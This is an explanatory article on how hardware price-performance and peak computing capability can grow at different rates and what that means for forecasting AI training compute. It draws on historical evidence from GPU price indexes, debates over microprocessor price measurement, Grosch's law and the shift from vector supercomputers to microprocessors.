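# Price-performance and peak capability in hardware forecasting: when the two separate, and what follows

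## What are price-performance and peak capability, and how can they separate?

Price-performance and peak capability both measure progress in computing hardware. Price-performance is computing speed per dollar. Peak capability is the most computing available at one time in one place, which may mean a single processor, machine or AI training run. Both usually rise when chips improve, so for long periods either one is a rough proxy for the other. But they have sometimes grown at clearly different rates for years, and a forecast based on the wrong one is then inaccurate.

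People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) watch these measures because models have generally improved as developers trained them with more computing. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Trends in AI* (2026), estimates that the computing behind leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, and it regards scale as the main driver of progress. If a forecaster has a guess at how much computing some ability takes, a hardware trend turns the guess into a date. (Better methods also lower the amount required; that trend, algorithmic efficiency, is separate from the hardware.)

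### Operations, speed and training compute

The unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. It is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, as Our World in Data explains in *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025). FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Older writing on supercomputers blurs the distinction, and the glossary of the National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) uses "flops" for the speed. A petaFLOP is 10^15 operations and an exaFLOP is 10^18.

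During training, a model processes large amounts of data and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model, measured in FLOP. A slow machine running for a year can perform the same number of operations as a fast one running for a day. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the total includes the compute used to train any pretrained model used as a component, while later fine-tuning goes in a separate column.

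For many models, an analyst can estimate training compute without knowing what hardware was used, by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training examples the model processes, and then by six. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations each connection requires per example. About two are in the forward pass (one multiplication and one addition), and about four are in the backward pass, which works out the corrections.

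Hardware-based estimates start from a chip's theoretical speed, the datasheet figure for how many FLOP/s its arithmetic units could perform if they were never idle. According to the National Research Council, engineers also call this "never-to-exceed performance". Real jobs fall well short of it, partly because data often arrives from memory more slowly than the chip can process it. In a large cluster, chips also wait for results to cross the network, and the work rarely divides evenly among them, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains.

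Utilisation is the share of theoretical speed that a real job achieves. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 30% to 50% for large training runs. The figure depends on the job as much as on the machine. In June 2026 LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, took first place on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest machines. It reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s, about 80% of its theoretical speed, on the linear-algebra test that decides the ranking, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). On another test, which more closely resembles data-heavy scientific work, it reached 0.022 exaFLOP/s, less than 1% of its theoretical speed.

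### Price-performance

Price-performance is theoretical speed divided by price, in FLOP/s per dollar, with prices adjusted for inflation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) covers GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI training, and includes only the purchase price, not the cost of electricity, cooling or buildings.

Nvidia's H100 chip accounted for most AI hardware spending in 2023 and 2024. Its theoretical speed is about 990 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). Epoch AI puts its typical price in 2023 at $30,000. Dividing speed by price gives about 33 billion FLOP/s per dollar.

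The same arithmetic works for a whole market. Epoch AI adds up the theoretical performance of the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides by the total that buyers spent on them, so a chip that few people buy hardly moves the average. By this measure price-performance grew about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. (How to measure speeds and prices is a matter of dispute, and the choice changes the growth rate.)

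People who rent computing pay for work done, so their natural unit is total operations per dollar. Converting operations per second per dollar into this unit requires an assumption about the hardware's useful life. If an H100's purchase price is spread over two years, as Epoch AI assumes, a dollar buys about 2 × 10^18 operations at full theoretical speed, excluding running costs.

Growth rates in this field often appear as doubling times. A quantity that grows by a constant factor g each year doubles every ln 2 / ln g years. Growth of 1.49 times a year therefore means doubling every 1.7 years, and growth of 5 times a year means doubling every 5.2 months.

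### Three kinds of peak

Supercomputer users have long drawn a similar distinction between value for money and power. The National Research Council describes "capability computing" as using the largest machine to solve a single problem, with performance judged by the time to a solution. "Capacity computing" uses smaller or cheaper machines for smaller problems and is judged by sustained performance per unit of cost. The Council noted that the two aims often conflict, because further cuts in the time to a solution raise the cost of each solution. Buyers with different aims may therefore choose different machines in the same year.

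Peak capability can mean three things, so a claim about "the peak" is ambiguous unless it specifies which. The peak of one processor is the theoretical speed of the fastest single chip. The peak of one machine is the speed of the largest set of processors that can work together on one job. Both are measured in FLOP/s. The peak of one training run is the most training compute that any developer has used for a single model. It is a total amount, measured in FLOP, so it depends on how long the run lasts as well as on speed.

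Even if processor improvement stalls, machines and training runs can keep growing, because builders can connect more chips and developers can train for longer. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) documented an earlier slowdown, with single-processor performance improving by more than 50% a year until about 2004 and more slowly afterwards. In the AI era, chips have kept improving, but training runs have grown much faster. Epoch AI found that, among leading models released since 2018, the speed of each chip grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips per run by 1.69, and the length of a run by 1.53.

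### An identity for training compute

The standard hardware-based estimate of training compute multiplies training time, number of chips, theoretical speed per chip, and utilisation. Epoch AI applies this method to ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. With a theoretical speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the estimate is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

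One substitution brings in money. The number of chips times the speed of each is the total speed of the hardware. That total also equals the price of the hardware times the speed that each dollar bought. So:

**training compute = (FLOP/s per dollar) × (dollars of hardware) × (seconds of training) × (utilisation)**

A thousand H100s, which cost $30 million at the 2023 price, perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

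The equation holds by definition, as long as the price-performance figure is for the chips used in the run and not the market average. "Dollars of hardware" is the purchase price of those chips, which is more than the cost of the run because the chips are used for other jobs afterwards. A developer who rents chips pays a single bill that covers both hardware and time, so training for longer costs more.

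The identity is shorter for the other two peaks, the theoretical speeds of a machine and of a single processor. Each equals price-performance times price. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much, after inflation, as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose only about 37-fold. The peak speed of a single processor grew faster than price-performance because buyers accepted much higher prices per processor.

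Since the terms multiply, their growth factors multiply too. If price-performance grows by a factor of 1.4 in a year and hardware budgets double, training compute grows by a factor of 2.8, other things being equal. The compute used in the largest training run can therefore grow faster than price-performance only through more spending, longer runs or better utilisation.

Utilisation and run length both have ceilings. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a developer already at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5. Beyond a certain run length, a developer does better by waiting and starting a shorter run with better chips and methods. Epoch AI puts that limit at about nine months and expects leading runs to reach it around 2027, with an interval of 2025 to 2029. Spending also has a limit, set by what developers can finance, but it is much further from where most of them began. A wide gap that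 lasts for many years will therefore mostly be due to increased spending.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer owns $10 million of hardware at 10 billion FLOP/s per dollar and trains for 100 days at 40% utilisation. Each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much speed as the year before. After five years the developer replaces all its hardware at the new prices and trains again for the same time at the same utilisation. In one version of the example its hardware budget stays flat, and in the other it doubles every year.

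| | Start | Year 5, flat budget | Year 5, budget doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s per dollar | 1.0 × 10^10 | 5.4 × 10^10 | 5.4 × 10^10 |
| Hardware budget | $10 million | $10 million | $320 million |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.5 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| Growth since start | | 5.4 times | 172 times |
| Share of growth from cheaper hardware | | 100% | 33% |

The 33% needs explaining because there is no obvious way to split 172-fold growth between cheaper hardware and bigger budgets. Cheaper hardware alone would have added 4.4 times the starting amount, and bigger budgets alone would have added 31 times. These add up to about 35 times, but the actual increase is 171 times. The rest comes from the two factors multiplying each other, so it doesn't naturally belong to either.

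Logarithms get around this because they turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 5.38 (the hardware factor) is 1.68, and that of 32 (the budget factor) is 3.47. They add up to 5.15, the logarithm of 172. Cheaper hardware accounts for 1.68 / 5.15, or 33%, of the total. Any base gives the same answer.

Epoch AI applies this method to real training runs. Its median growth factors since 2018 imply that faster chips contributed about 27% of the growth in training compute, larger numbers of chips 41%, and longer runs 33%. It left utilisation out of the main split because the data were thin and utilisation grew only slightly, by a factor of about 1.1 a year. The 27% is not the share due to cheaper computing, because a faster chip may also cost more. In the comparison of the GB300 with the P100, on a logarithmic scale, about a third of the gain in speed corresponds to the higher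 price.

These shares do not establish causes. Falling prices may be part of the reason developers spent more, but the method would still count the extra dollars under spending.

### Two directions of decoupling

Decoupling is a period of years in which price-performance and peak capability grow at clearly different rates. Whether it has happened can depend on whether peak capability is measured for individual chips or for the largest training runs. Across 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years and speed per chip every 2.31 years, so the two barely decoupled. Training compute, however, has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to higher spending. A forecaster who looked only at individual chips could reasonably have treated the two measures as interchangeable, and would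 have badly underestimated the largest training runs.

Either measure can grow faster than the other. When peak capability grows faster than price-performance, the gap widens between the most powerful systems and what an ordinary budget can buy. This matters because peak capability determines who first reaches a new level of computing. When price-performance grows faster, the most powerful systems may barely improve, but the cost of matching them keeps falling, which determines how many others can follow.

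The invented developer's case shows how widely price-performance and peak capability can separate. After five years, anyone can repeat its original $10 million run with $1.9 million of hardware, whichever budget the developer followed. But a rival that keeps its hardware budget at $10 million would need another ten years of the same price declines to match the 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP run, unless better algorithms let it catch up sooner.

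## How much does the result depend on what is measured?

Published estimates of how much more computing speed a dollar buys each year range from about 15% to nearly 80%. Over ten years, the low rate multiplies price-performance by about four, and the high rate by more than 300.

Two of the most widely separated figures come from one organisation, AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared earlier datasets, mostly of ordinary processors (CPUs), and concluded that computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter of a century. AI Impacts (2017) then looked at the cheapest recent graphics chips and found that tenfold growth was taking 10 to 16 years. In 2019 Asya Bergal estimated that the price-performance of graphics chips doubled every 4.4 years, according to a comparison of earlier work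 by Epoch AI. The most detailed study of AI chips is by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

| Source | What it counts | Period | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Several datasets, mostly CPUs | About 1990–2015 | 1.2 years | 78% |
| AI Impacts | Cheapest GPUs, 32-bit | To 2017 | 3.0–4.8 years | 15–26% |
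| Bergal | GPUs, 32-bit | To 2019 | 4.4 years | 17% |
| Epoch AI | 470 GPU models, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia datacentre GPUs, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 2.0 years | 41% |
| Epoch AI | Average dollar spent on AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 49% |
| Same series | First part | 2023 to mid-2024 | 12 years | 6% |
| Same series | Second part | Mid-2024 to end of 2025 | About 1 year | About 100% |

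The last three rows use the same data. Epoch AI holds the price of most chips constant over time, so its average changes mainly when buyers switch from one chip to another. The average hardly rose while buyers were choosing H100s, then rose steeply as they moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, so a trend measured over less than one product generation mostly reflects when buyers upgraded.

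Errors in the data also matter more over short periods. Grace (2017), introducing the AI Impacts result, described the price and performance records as "a real mess". She noted that a trend spanning ten or fifteen powers of ten can remain clear despite large errors in single points, but an error of half a power of ten can hide several years of recent progress. She called the slowdown tentative. AI Impacts added that its remaining errors probably favoured believable results, because it had gone back and checked when results seemed unbelievable.

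### Nvidia's datacentre chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected specifications for 102 datacentre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. They fitted an exponential curve to each quantity, first as a raw figure and then divided by release price. FP16, FP32 and FP64 are number formats that use 16, 32 and 64 bits; more bits give more precision and usually less speed.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth a year | Growth a year per dollar |
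|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 1.43 years | 62% | 41% |
| FP32 speed | 1.67 years | 51% | 31% |
| FP64 speed | 2.05–3.79 years | 20–40% | As low as 5% |
| Memory size | 3.29 years | 23% | 9% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 years | 23% | 8% |
| Release price | 5.03 years | 15% | |
| Power consumption | About 15 years | 5% | |

The range for FP64 reflects the difference between chips with many 64-bit units and chips with few. Jobs that wait for data depend on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip and its memory. Bandwidth per dollar doubles about every nine years, compared with every two years for FP16 arithmetic per dollar.

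Each year's fastest chip improved faster than chips overall, with FP16 speed rising 69% a year. Its price also rose faster, by 23% a year, so its speed per dollar grew two or three percentage points more slowly than average.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis of about 170 devices gave much lower growth in speed, at 36% a year for FP16 and 28% for FP32. Del Sozzo and colleagues say the difference arises because Epoch AI included many less common chips and separated ordinary arithmetic from the work of Tensor Cores, the units that Nvidia added in 2017 to multiply matrices. Del Sozzo and colleagues pool the two because the hardware for each competes for space on the same chip. The two studies' growth rates for price-performance are closer, at 41% against 30% for FP16 and 31% against 30% for FP32.

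The price data are the weakest part of the study. Nvidia rarely publishes a retail price for its best datacentre chips, and large customers negotiate. The researchers had to drop about a third of the chips from the per-dollar analysis. They also did not adjust prices for inflation, but this matters less. In Epoch AI's series for 2023 to 2025, growth is 49% a year with the adjustment and 45% without it.

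### Number formats

Bergal's study shows how much the number format can matter. Price-performance doubled every 4.4 years in FP32 (17% a year) and every 3.0 years in FP16 (26% a year). It doubled every 1.8 years (47% a year) in FP16 with fused multiply-add, an instruction that performs a multiplication and an addition together. Epoch AI doubted the fastest rate because it suspected the figure came from following only record-setting chips, with nine data points. In Epoch AI's own dataset, the 91 chips with FP16 data showed no significant difference from FP32.

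Changing the number format partway through a series distorts the result more. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is the claim that GPUs improve much faster than older processors did. Nvidia's 2024 version compares the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. That is roughly a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year.

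Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the comparison covers only five chips and mixes different kinds of operation. Halving the width of a number usually doubles the speed, so going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for about a fourfold gain. The B200 figure also assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles theoretical speed when at least half the numbers in each small group are zeros. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year. Shorter numbers do benefit AI developers who can use them, but the trend cannot continue for long because only two more halvings are possible from four bits.

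A milder version of the same objection applies to the researchers' FP16 series. Nvidia's older chips had no 16-bit hardware, so the series uses their FP32 speed until 2016. 16-bit units and then Tensor Cores raised FP16 speed about tenfold. The series accurately describes what a buyer gained, since the older chips had no faster way to do 16-bit work. But these were one-time gains, so 62% a year may be too high to project forward.

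Epoch AI's series for 2023 to 2025 avoids most of the problem by multiplying each chip's speed by how many bits it uses for each number, so doubling the speed by halving the bits leaves the score unchanged.

Which chip is fastest can depend on the number format. In 2025 AMD's best datacentre GPU was 12% faster than Nvidia's in FP16 and about 63 times as fast in FP64, while Nvidia's was about seven times as fast as AMD's in FP32. Nvidia had given up 64-bit units to make room for AI arithmetic. A physicist running simulations in FP64 and an AI developer would therefore draw opposite conclusions about whether Nvidia's top chip improved after 2022.

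### Cheapest chip or average purchase

Much of the disagreement between AI Impacts and Epoch AI disappears when both track the hardware that offers the most speed per dollar. When Epoch AI fitted a trend to the best chip by this measure in each month, speed per dollar doubled every 2.95 years. That is 26% a year, which is at the fast end of AI Impacts' range. For the GPUs that machine-learning researchers used, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.07 years, but it suspected that laboratories had just moved to better chips as their budgets grew.

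The best performance per dollar available and the average across actual purchases can also improve at different times. In Epoch AI's recent data, Google's TPU v6e was the best value throughout the five quarters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, at nearly six times the performance per dollar of an H100. That figure barely changed over the period, while the average for all purchases more than doubled, the fastest improvement in the series.

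However, few buyers could have bought the TPU at that price. Google designs the chip for its own use, and Epoch AI values it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Epoch AI values Nvidia's chips at their sale price, which includes Nvidia's profit. The average also includes chips that buyers chose for lack of a better option, such as the H20. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export limits, and it offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar.

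When sales data are missing, researchers have to guess how much weight to give each type of chip. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, combined CPUs and GPUs into one index of the cost of computing. Price-performance grew about 4% a year from 2015 if GPUs made up 5% of use by 2022, and about 21% a year if they made up half.

### List prices, sale prices and rent

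Rental prices also depend on what is measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 an hour on an H100 cost $2.74 according to an index of completed rentals, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The index covers cloud companies that specialise in AI and gives more weight to large rentals. The median comes from 36 listings by 34 providers. Because the two cover different deals over different days, the gap between them is not a reliable measure of how much customers negotiate off the advertised rate.

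The gap between advertised rents and those of completed rentals is still large enough to distort a forecast. At full theoretical speed, a dollar buys about 1.0 × 10^18 operations at the advertised rent and 1.3 × 10^18 at the lower rent of completed rentals. A forecaster who used advertised rates one year and completed rentals the next would record a 29% improvement even if the market had not changed. That is almost a year of progress on Epoch AI's 2006–2021 trend.

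Buying an H100 looks cheaper than renting one at either price, before counting what the owner spends on a server, electricity and a building, and any time the chip sits idle. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000, spread over two years, a dollar spent on the chip buys about 2.4 × 10^18 operations. Continuous rental costs as much as the chip after 13 months at $2.74 an hour, or ten months at $3.53.

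Purchase and rental prices can also move in opposite directions. The H100's purchase price fell about 7% a year between 2023 and 2025, but chip rents rose during 2026, and the index of completed rentals rose 4.6% in the 30 days to mid-October. Rents depend on competition and demand as well as on hardware. Coyle and Hampton found that British cloud prices fell fastest around late 2013, when a new provider entered the market. In 2015, cloud computing cost about a hundred times as much as other ways of obtaining the same operations, by AI Impacts' estimate, and its price roughly halved over the next two and a half years.

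### Whole systems and achieved speed

Chip prices leave out much of what a large computer costs. Epoch AI counts the accelerator card or module but not the rest of the server. If servers and networks added a constant proportion to the cost, the estimated growth rate of price-performance would still be right, but its level would be wrong. Forecasting the cost of a training run requires the level too. In 2017 AI Impacts put top supercomputers at about $3 per billion FLOP/s, well above the cheapest GPUs on the same measure.

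Theoretical speed likewise distorts the trend only if the share of it that real jobs achieve changes over time. AI Impacts assumed that this share was roughly constant, then checked with Passmark, a benchmark that times GPUs on actual tasks. Among the best-value GPUs, Passmark performance per dollar grew tenfold in about 12 years, which is within the range calculated from theoretical speeds. The slowdown AI Impacts reported up to 2017 was therefore not caused by using datasheet speeds. The assumption is less safe for AI chips, because their FP16 speed has outgrown memory bandwidth by about 30% a year.

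On CPUs, the answer depends on what the benchmark asks the machine to do. Coyle and Hampton used tests from SPEC, an industry body, that time real programs. The "speed" tests time a single task, and the "rate" tests count how many tasks a machine completes in a given time, which rewards chips with several processing cores. After 2015 the cost of decimal arithmetic fell about 9% a year on the rate test and rose about 15% a year on the speed test. (They report changes in logarithms, converted here to ordinary percentages.)

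### The dispute over microprocessor prices

Economists have also argued over these choices, which matter beyond AI forecasts because chip prices feed into estimates of national productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published a producer price index for microprocessors until April 2015. According to Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, the index fell about 50% a year in the late 1990s, 11% a year between late 2007 and late 2011, and only 3% a year from then until early 2015.

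Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, argued that the official method had stopped working. A matched-model index, which they believed the Bureau used, compares the price of each chip with the price of the same chip in the previous period. This captures progress as long as old chips get cheaper when better ones appear. If a new chip is twice as fast as an old one at the same price, and the old one stays at its list price, the index shows no change. Within a year of introduction, Intel, the dominant producer, had cut the list price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001, but of only about 20% of those it introduced from 2010 to 2012.

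Their alternative was a hedonic index, which uses a regression to separate changes in price from changes in quality. For each pair of neighbouring years they estimated:

**ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (1 in the second year, 0 in the first)**

One index tracks the price of chips of fixed performance. It measures performance with SPEC scores and uses only the first four quarters of each chip's list prices, since later list prices might not reflect what buyers paid. This index fell 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, while the official index fell 6% a year. Using all the list prices reduced the annual decline to 27%. Replacing SPEC scores with technical specifications, such as clock speed and the number of cores, reduced it to 14%.

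Flamm concluded that the 42% was most likely a statistical artefact. A chip's features affect its manufacturing cost as well as its speed, so a regression that controls only for speed can attribute price changes caused by those features to the passage of time. He demonstrated this with an invented market in which the true quality-adjusted price fell by $10 but a regression that controlled only for speed estimated a fall of $75. His own index, which controlled for a long list of specifications, fell only 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. He also pointed to slower declines in memory chip prices and to Intel's shifting accounts of its manufacturing costs.

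The simulation shows that the bias can be large, but its size in the simulation depends on numbers Flamm chose. Byrne and colleagues had a substantial objection to indexes like his. Their own index based on chip specifications implied that chip quality did not improve at all after 2010, even though SPEC scores kept rising.

Neither index measures price-performance as AI forecasters use the term. In the later regressions of Byrne and colleagues, b is about 2.6, so a chip 10% faster sold for about 28% more. When price rises that steeply with speed, the cost of a chip of fixed speed falls faster than the cost per unit of speed. Coyle and Hampton worked directly with cost per unit of performance. Averaged over the SPEC tests, CPU performance per dollar grew about 57% a year from 2000 to 2005, 23% from 2005 to 2015, and 3% from 2015 to 2022. These figures support Byrne and colleagues against the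 official statistics, which showed much less progress before 2015, and they support Flamm on the slowdown. Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown to the mid-2010s, although most of their regressions also show one after 2005.

### Which claims of decoupling hold up

On every measure in the table, price-performance grew far more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs, which grew 4.4-fold a year. This was true even in the months when the performance bought by the average dollar was growing fast enough to double in a year. The choice of measure does affect how much of the growth in training compute cheaper hardware can explain. On a logarithmic scale, price-performance growth of 17% a year would account for 11% of it, and growth of 49% for 27%.

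For single chips, whether speed and speed per dollar grow at different rates depends on which chips are sampled. In Nvidia's datacentre range, FP32 speed grew 51% a year and FP32 speed per dollar 31%. In Epoch AI's broader collection, which includes other kinds of GPU, the figures were 28% and 30%, so the gap disappears. The gap among datacentre chips comes from their rising prices, so it remains when speed is measured in a different number format.

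Claims about slowdowns lasting only a few years need more caution. Growth to 2017 was weak for the cheapest GPUs on both theoretical and measured speed, but the chips AI researchers used improved faster over the longer period to 2021. The flat stretch from 2023 to mid-2024 reflects the interval between two Nvidia generations.

Clock speeds, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, stopped rising around 2004. Computing continued to get cheaper from 2006 to 2009 on every index, including Flamm's, which fell 35% a year. After 2010 the indexes differ. Byrne and colleagues' index shows prices falling as fast as before, while Flamm's shows that they had nearly stopped falling, so whether price and clock speed were still separating depends on which index is right.

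## When did computing get cheaper while the fastest processors stalled?

This happened twice. Between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, the custom-built processors in the most powerful supercomputers improved slowly while cheap, mass-produced microprocessors caught up with them. Around 2004, microprocessor clock speeds stopped rising, although computing kept getting cheaper. In both periods, the fastest processors still improved, but much more slowly than before or than their cheaper rivals.

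### Grosch's law

In the 1950s and 1960s, buyers had reason to think that price-performance and peak capability could not separate, because the most powerful computer was supposed to be the best value as well. According to Grosch's law, which takes its name from the American computer scientist Herbert Grosch, computing power rises with the square of a machine's price:

**speed = k × price²**

Here k is the same for all computers from the same date. A computer that costs twice as much is four times as fast, so each operation on it costs half as much. Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) quotes Grosch's 1953 paper, which stated the rule. He wrote that to make a calculation ten times cheaper, you must do it a hundred times as fast. At the time, a multiplication cost about four cents on a desk calculator, while a big computer could do a million multiplications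 in an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent.

In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, Grosch recalled basing the law on a rough plot of a few machines, drawn on scrap graph paper in 1949 or 1950. They included desk calculators, punched-card equipment and the early electronic computer ENIAC, and he guessed the prices of one-off machines. He also said that manufacturers later used the law to set their prices, which made it partly self-fulfilling. A good fit in later data is therefore weak evidence that large computers cost less to build per unit of work.

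Kenneth Knight ran the best-known test of Grosch's law in the 1960s. He collected data on 225 computers from 1944 to 1963 and another 63 from 1963 to 1967, combined about 30 characteristics of each into one measure of speed, and compared speed with rent. If Grosch was right, speed should rise with rent to the power of 2. For machines from 1950 to 1961, Knight found an exponent of 2.18 on commercial work and 1.92 on scientific work. Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) refitted his data and got 2.38 and 3.56, but did not explain why its scientific exponent was so much higher than Knight's. For 1963 to 1967, both analyses found exponents between 2.5 and 3.1.

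By these figures, large machines were an even better bargain than Grosch had claimed. But Knight did not give a source for his rental prices, which manufacturers could adjust for each customer.

Larger computers' price-performance advantage had weakened or disappeared by the 1980s. Phillip Ein-Dor's *Grosch's law re-revisited* (1985) found that the law seemed to hold among machines of similar size and power, but not between groups such as minicomputers and supercomputers. Haim Mendelson's *Economies of scale in computing* (1987) found no advantage to size. According to Shape of Code, the public data after Knight are too sparse to show when the advantage declined.

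### Vector supercomputers

For a while, the fastest machines still cost about the same per operation as ordinary ones. The Cray-1, first shipped in 1976, was the world's fastest supercomputer until 1982, according to HPE's *A supercomputing journey inspired by curiosity*. The National Research Council estimates that sustained computing cost roughly the same per operation on a Cray-1 as on the Apple II, a home computer that was then the best value on the market. Most Cray customers were government laboratories and large companies, while AI researchers mostly used far smaller machines.

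The Cray-1 was a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole list of numbers. It works like an assembly line, starting on each number before finishing the previous one. *FAQ-1 Cray Supercomputer families 1978 .. 1999* gives an example in which ten operations take 38 clock cycles instead of the 200 they would take one after another.

Later Crays had faster processors and more of them. The T90 figures below come from TOP500's *The Cray Y-MP T90 (Triton)* (1996), and the rest come from the same FAQ.

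| Year | Machine | Theoretical speed per processor (billion FLOP/s) | Maximum number of processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Cray-1 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 1982 | X-MP | 0.235 | 4 |
| 1988 | Y-MP | 0.333 | 8 |
| 1991 | C90 | 1 | 16 |
| 1995 | T90 | 1.82 | 32 |

Speed per processor grew 11.4-fold in 19 years, or 14% a year. The whole machine's speed grew 364-fold, or 36% a year, because Cray also increased the number of processors from one to 32.

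Microprocessors, which fit an entire processor on one chip, improved much faster. Manufacturers sold them by the million for personal computers and workstations. In *Vector Architectures*, Espasa, Valero and Smith put the growth of microprocessors' theoretical speed at 60% a year. The National Research Council found almost the same rate, 59% a year from 1988 to 2004, on a benchmark that times real programs. At 60% a year, microprocessors gained as much speed in about five years as Cray's processors did in 19.

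At least until 1990, the stall was less severe than it appears from Cray's own machines. That year, the Japanese company NEC introduced the SX-3, whose processors each had a theoretical speed of 5.5 billion FLOP/s. Processor speed had grown 29% a year from the Cray-1 to the SX-3. But the processors in NEC's next machine, the SX-4 of 1996, reached only 2 billion FLOP/s each. By then, makers of custom processors had moved to CMOS, the manufacturing process used for microprocessors, and so had lost the advantage of faster circuits.

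### The attack of the killer micros

Eugene Brooks of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, predicted in 1989 that "killer micros" would take over supercomputing. He argued this at a conference that year and in an online discussion, McCalpin's *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS* (1989), where several supercomputer users and engineers objected.

Brooks noted that Intel's i860 microprocessor already beat a Cray X-MP on one scalar program (a program that handles one number at a time), even though the i860's compiler was immature. He expected microprocessors to win on vector work too within a few years, once memory chips could supply data fast enough. The fastest parts would then also be the cheapest, and supercomputers would consist of hundreds or thousands of ordinary microprocessors, with only the network between them needing a special design.

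Eric Raymond, a programmer, gave the economic reason in the same discussion. Development money goes to the products that sell most, so manufacturers could afford to push mass-market chips to densities that nobody had thought possible. A company that sold a few dozen supercomputers had to recover its design costs from those sales.

Robert Colwell, an engineer at the computer maker Multiflow, replied that supercomputers were expensive because of the memory systems that kept their arithmetic units busy, and that microprocessors would need the same memory systems to do the same work. John McCalpin, who ran large calculations of the kind supercomputers were meant for, had programs that ran over 100 times faster on an ETA-10G supercomputer than on a machine with a standard microprocessor. Jobs that took hundreds of hours on the ETA would have taken more than a year on the microprocessor machine.

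McCalpin's programs ran only 20 times faster on the ETA supercomputer than on a new workstation that also had vector hardware. Anyone who got less than 1.2 hours a day on the ETA, a twentieth of 24 hours, would finish sooner on a workstation running all day. George Seibel, another participant, pointed out that most Cray users shared their machine. For them, computing per dollar mattered more than peak speed, because each person got only part of the machine's capacity.

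Another worry was Amdahl's law, which limits how much a job can gain from extra processors. If a fraction f of the work has to run in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among N processors, then:

**speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / N)**

If 5% of a program's work must run in sequence, a thousand processors can make it 19.6 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster. According to the National Research Council, engineers in the early 1980s generally expected this limit, known as Amdahl's law, to hold many important programs to speed-ups in the tens or low hundreds.

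Brooks was largely right about what supercomputers would be made of. In June 1993, 310 of the 500 systems on the first TOP500 list were vector machines. By November 1997 only 108 were, and their share of the list's total theoretical speed had fallen from 43% to 17%. Over the same period, that total grew from 1.8 trillion to 24.2 trillion FLOP/s, or about 80% a year. Espasa and colleagues attribute the decline of vector machines mainly to cost. They write that customers began to talk about speed per dollar instead of peak speed once cheap and powerful microprocessors were available.

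In *Observations on Supercomputing Alternatives* (1996), the designer Gordon Bell recalled predicting in 1989 that someone would build a trillion-FLOP/s machine from killer micros by mid-1995, for $30 million. Intel's ASCI Red reached that speed in December 1996, about 18 months later than he predicted. The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant* puts its cost at $72 million in 2023 dollars, about the same as Bell's $30 million after inflation.

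According to the same article, a Cray-1A cost $36.8 million in 1977, also in 2023 dollars. Between that machine and ASCI Red, theoretical speed grew about 9,000-fold, or 58% a year, and speed per dollar grew 52% a year. The peak speed of whole machines therefore grew about as fast as price-performance, even while Cray's processors were improving at 14% a year, and the budget for the largest machines only had to double in 20 years.

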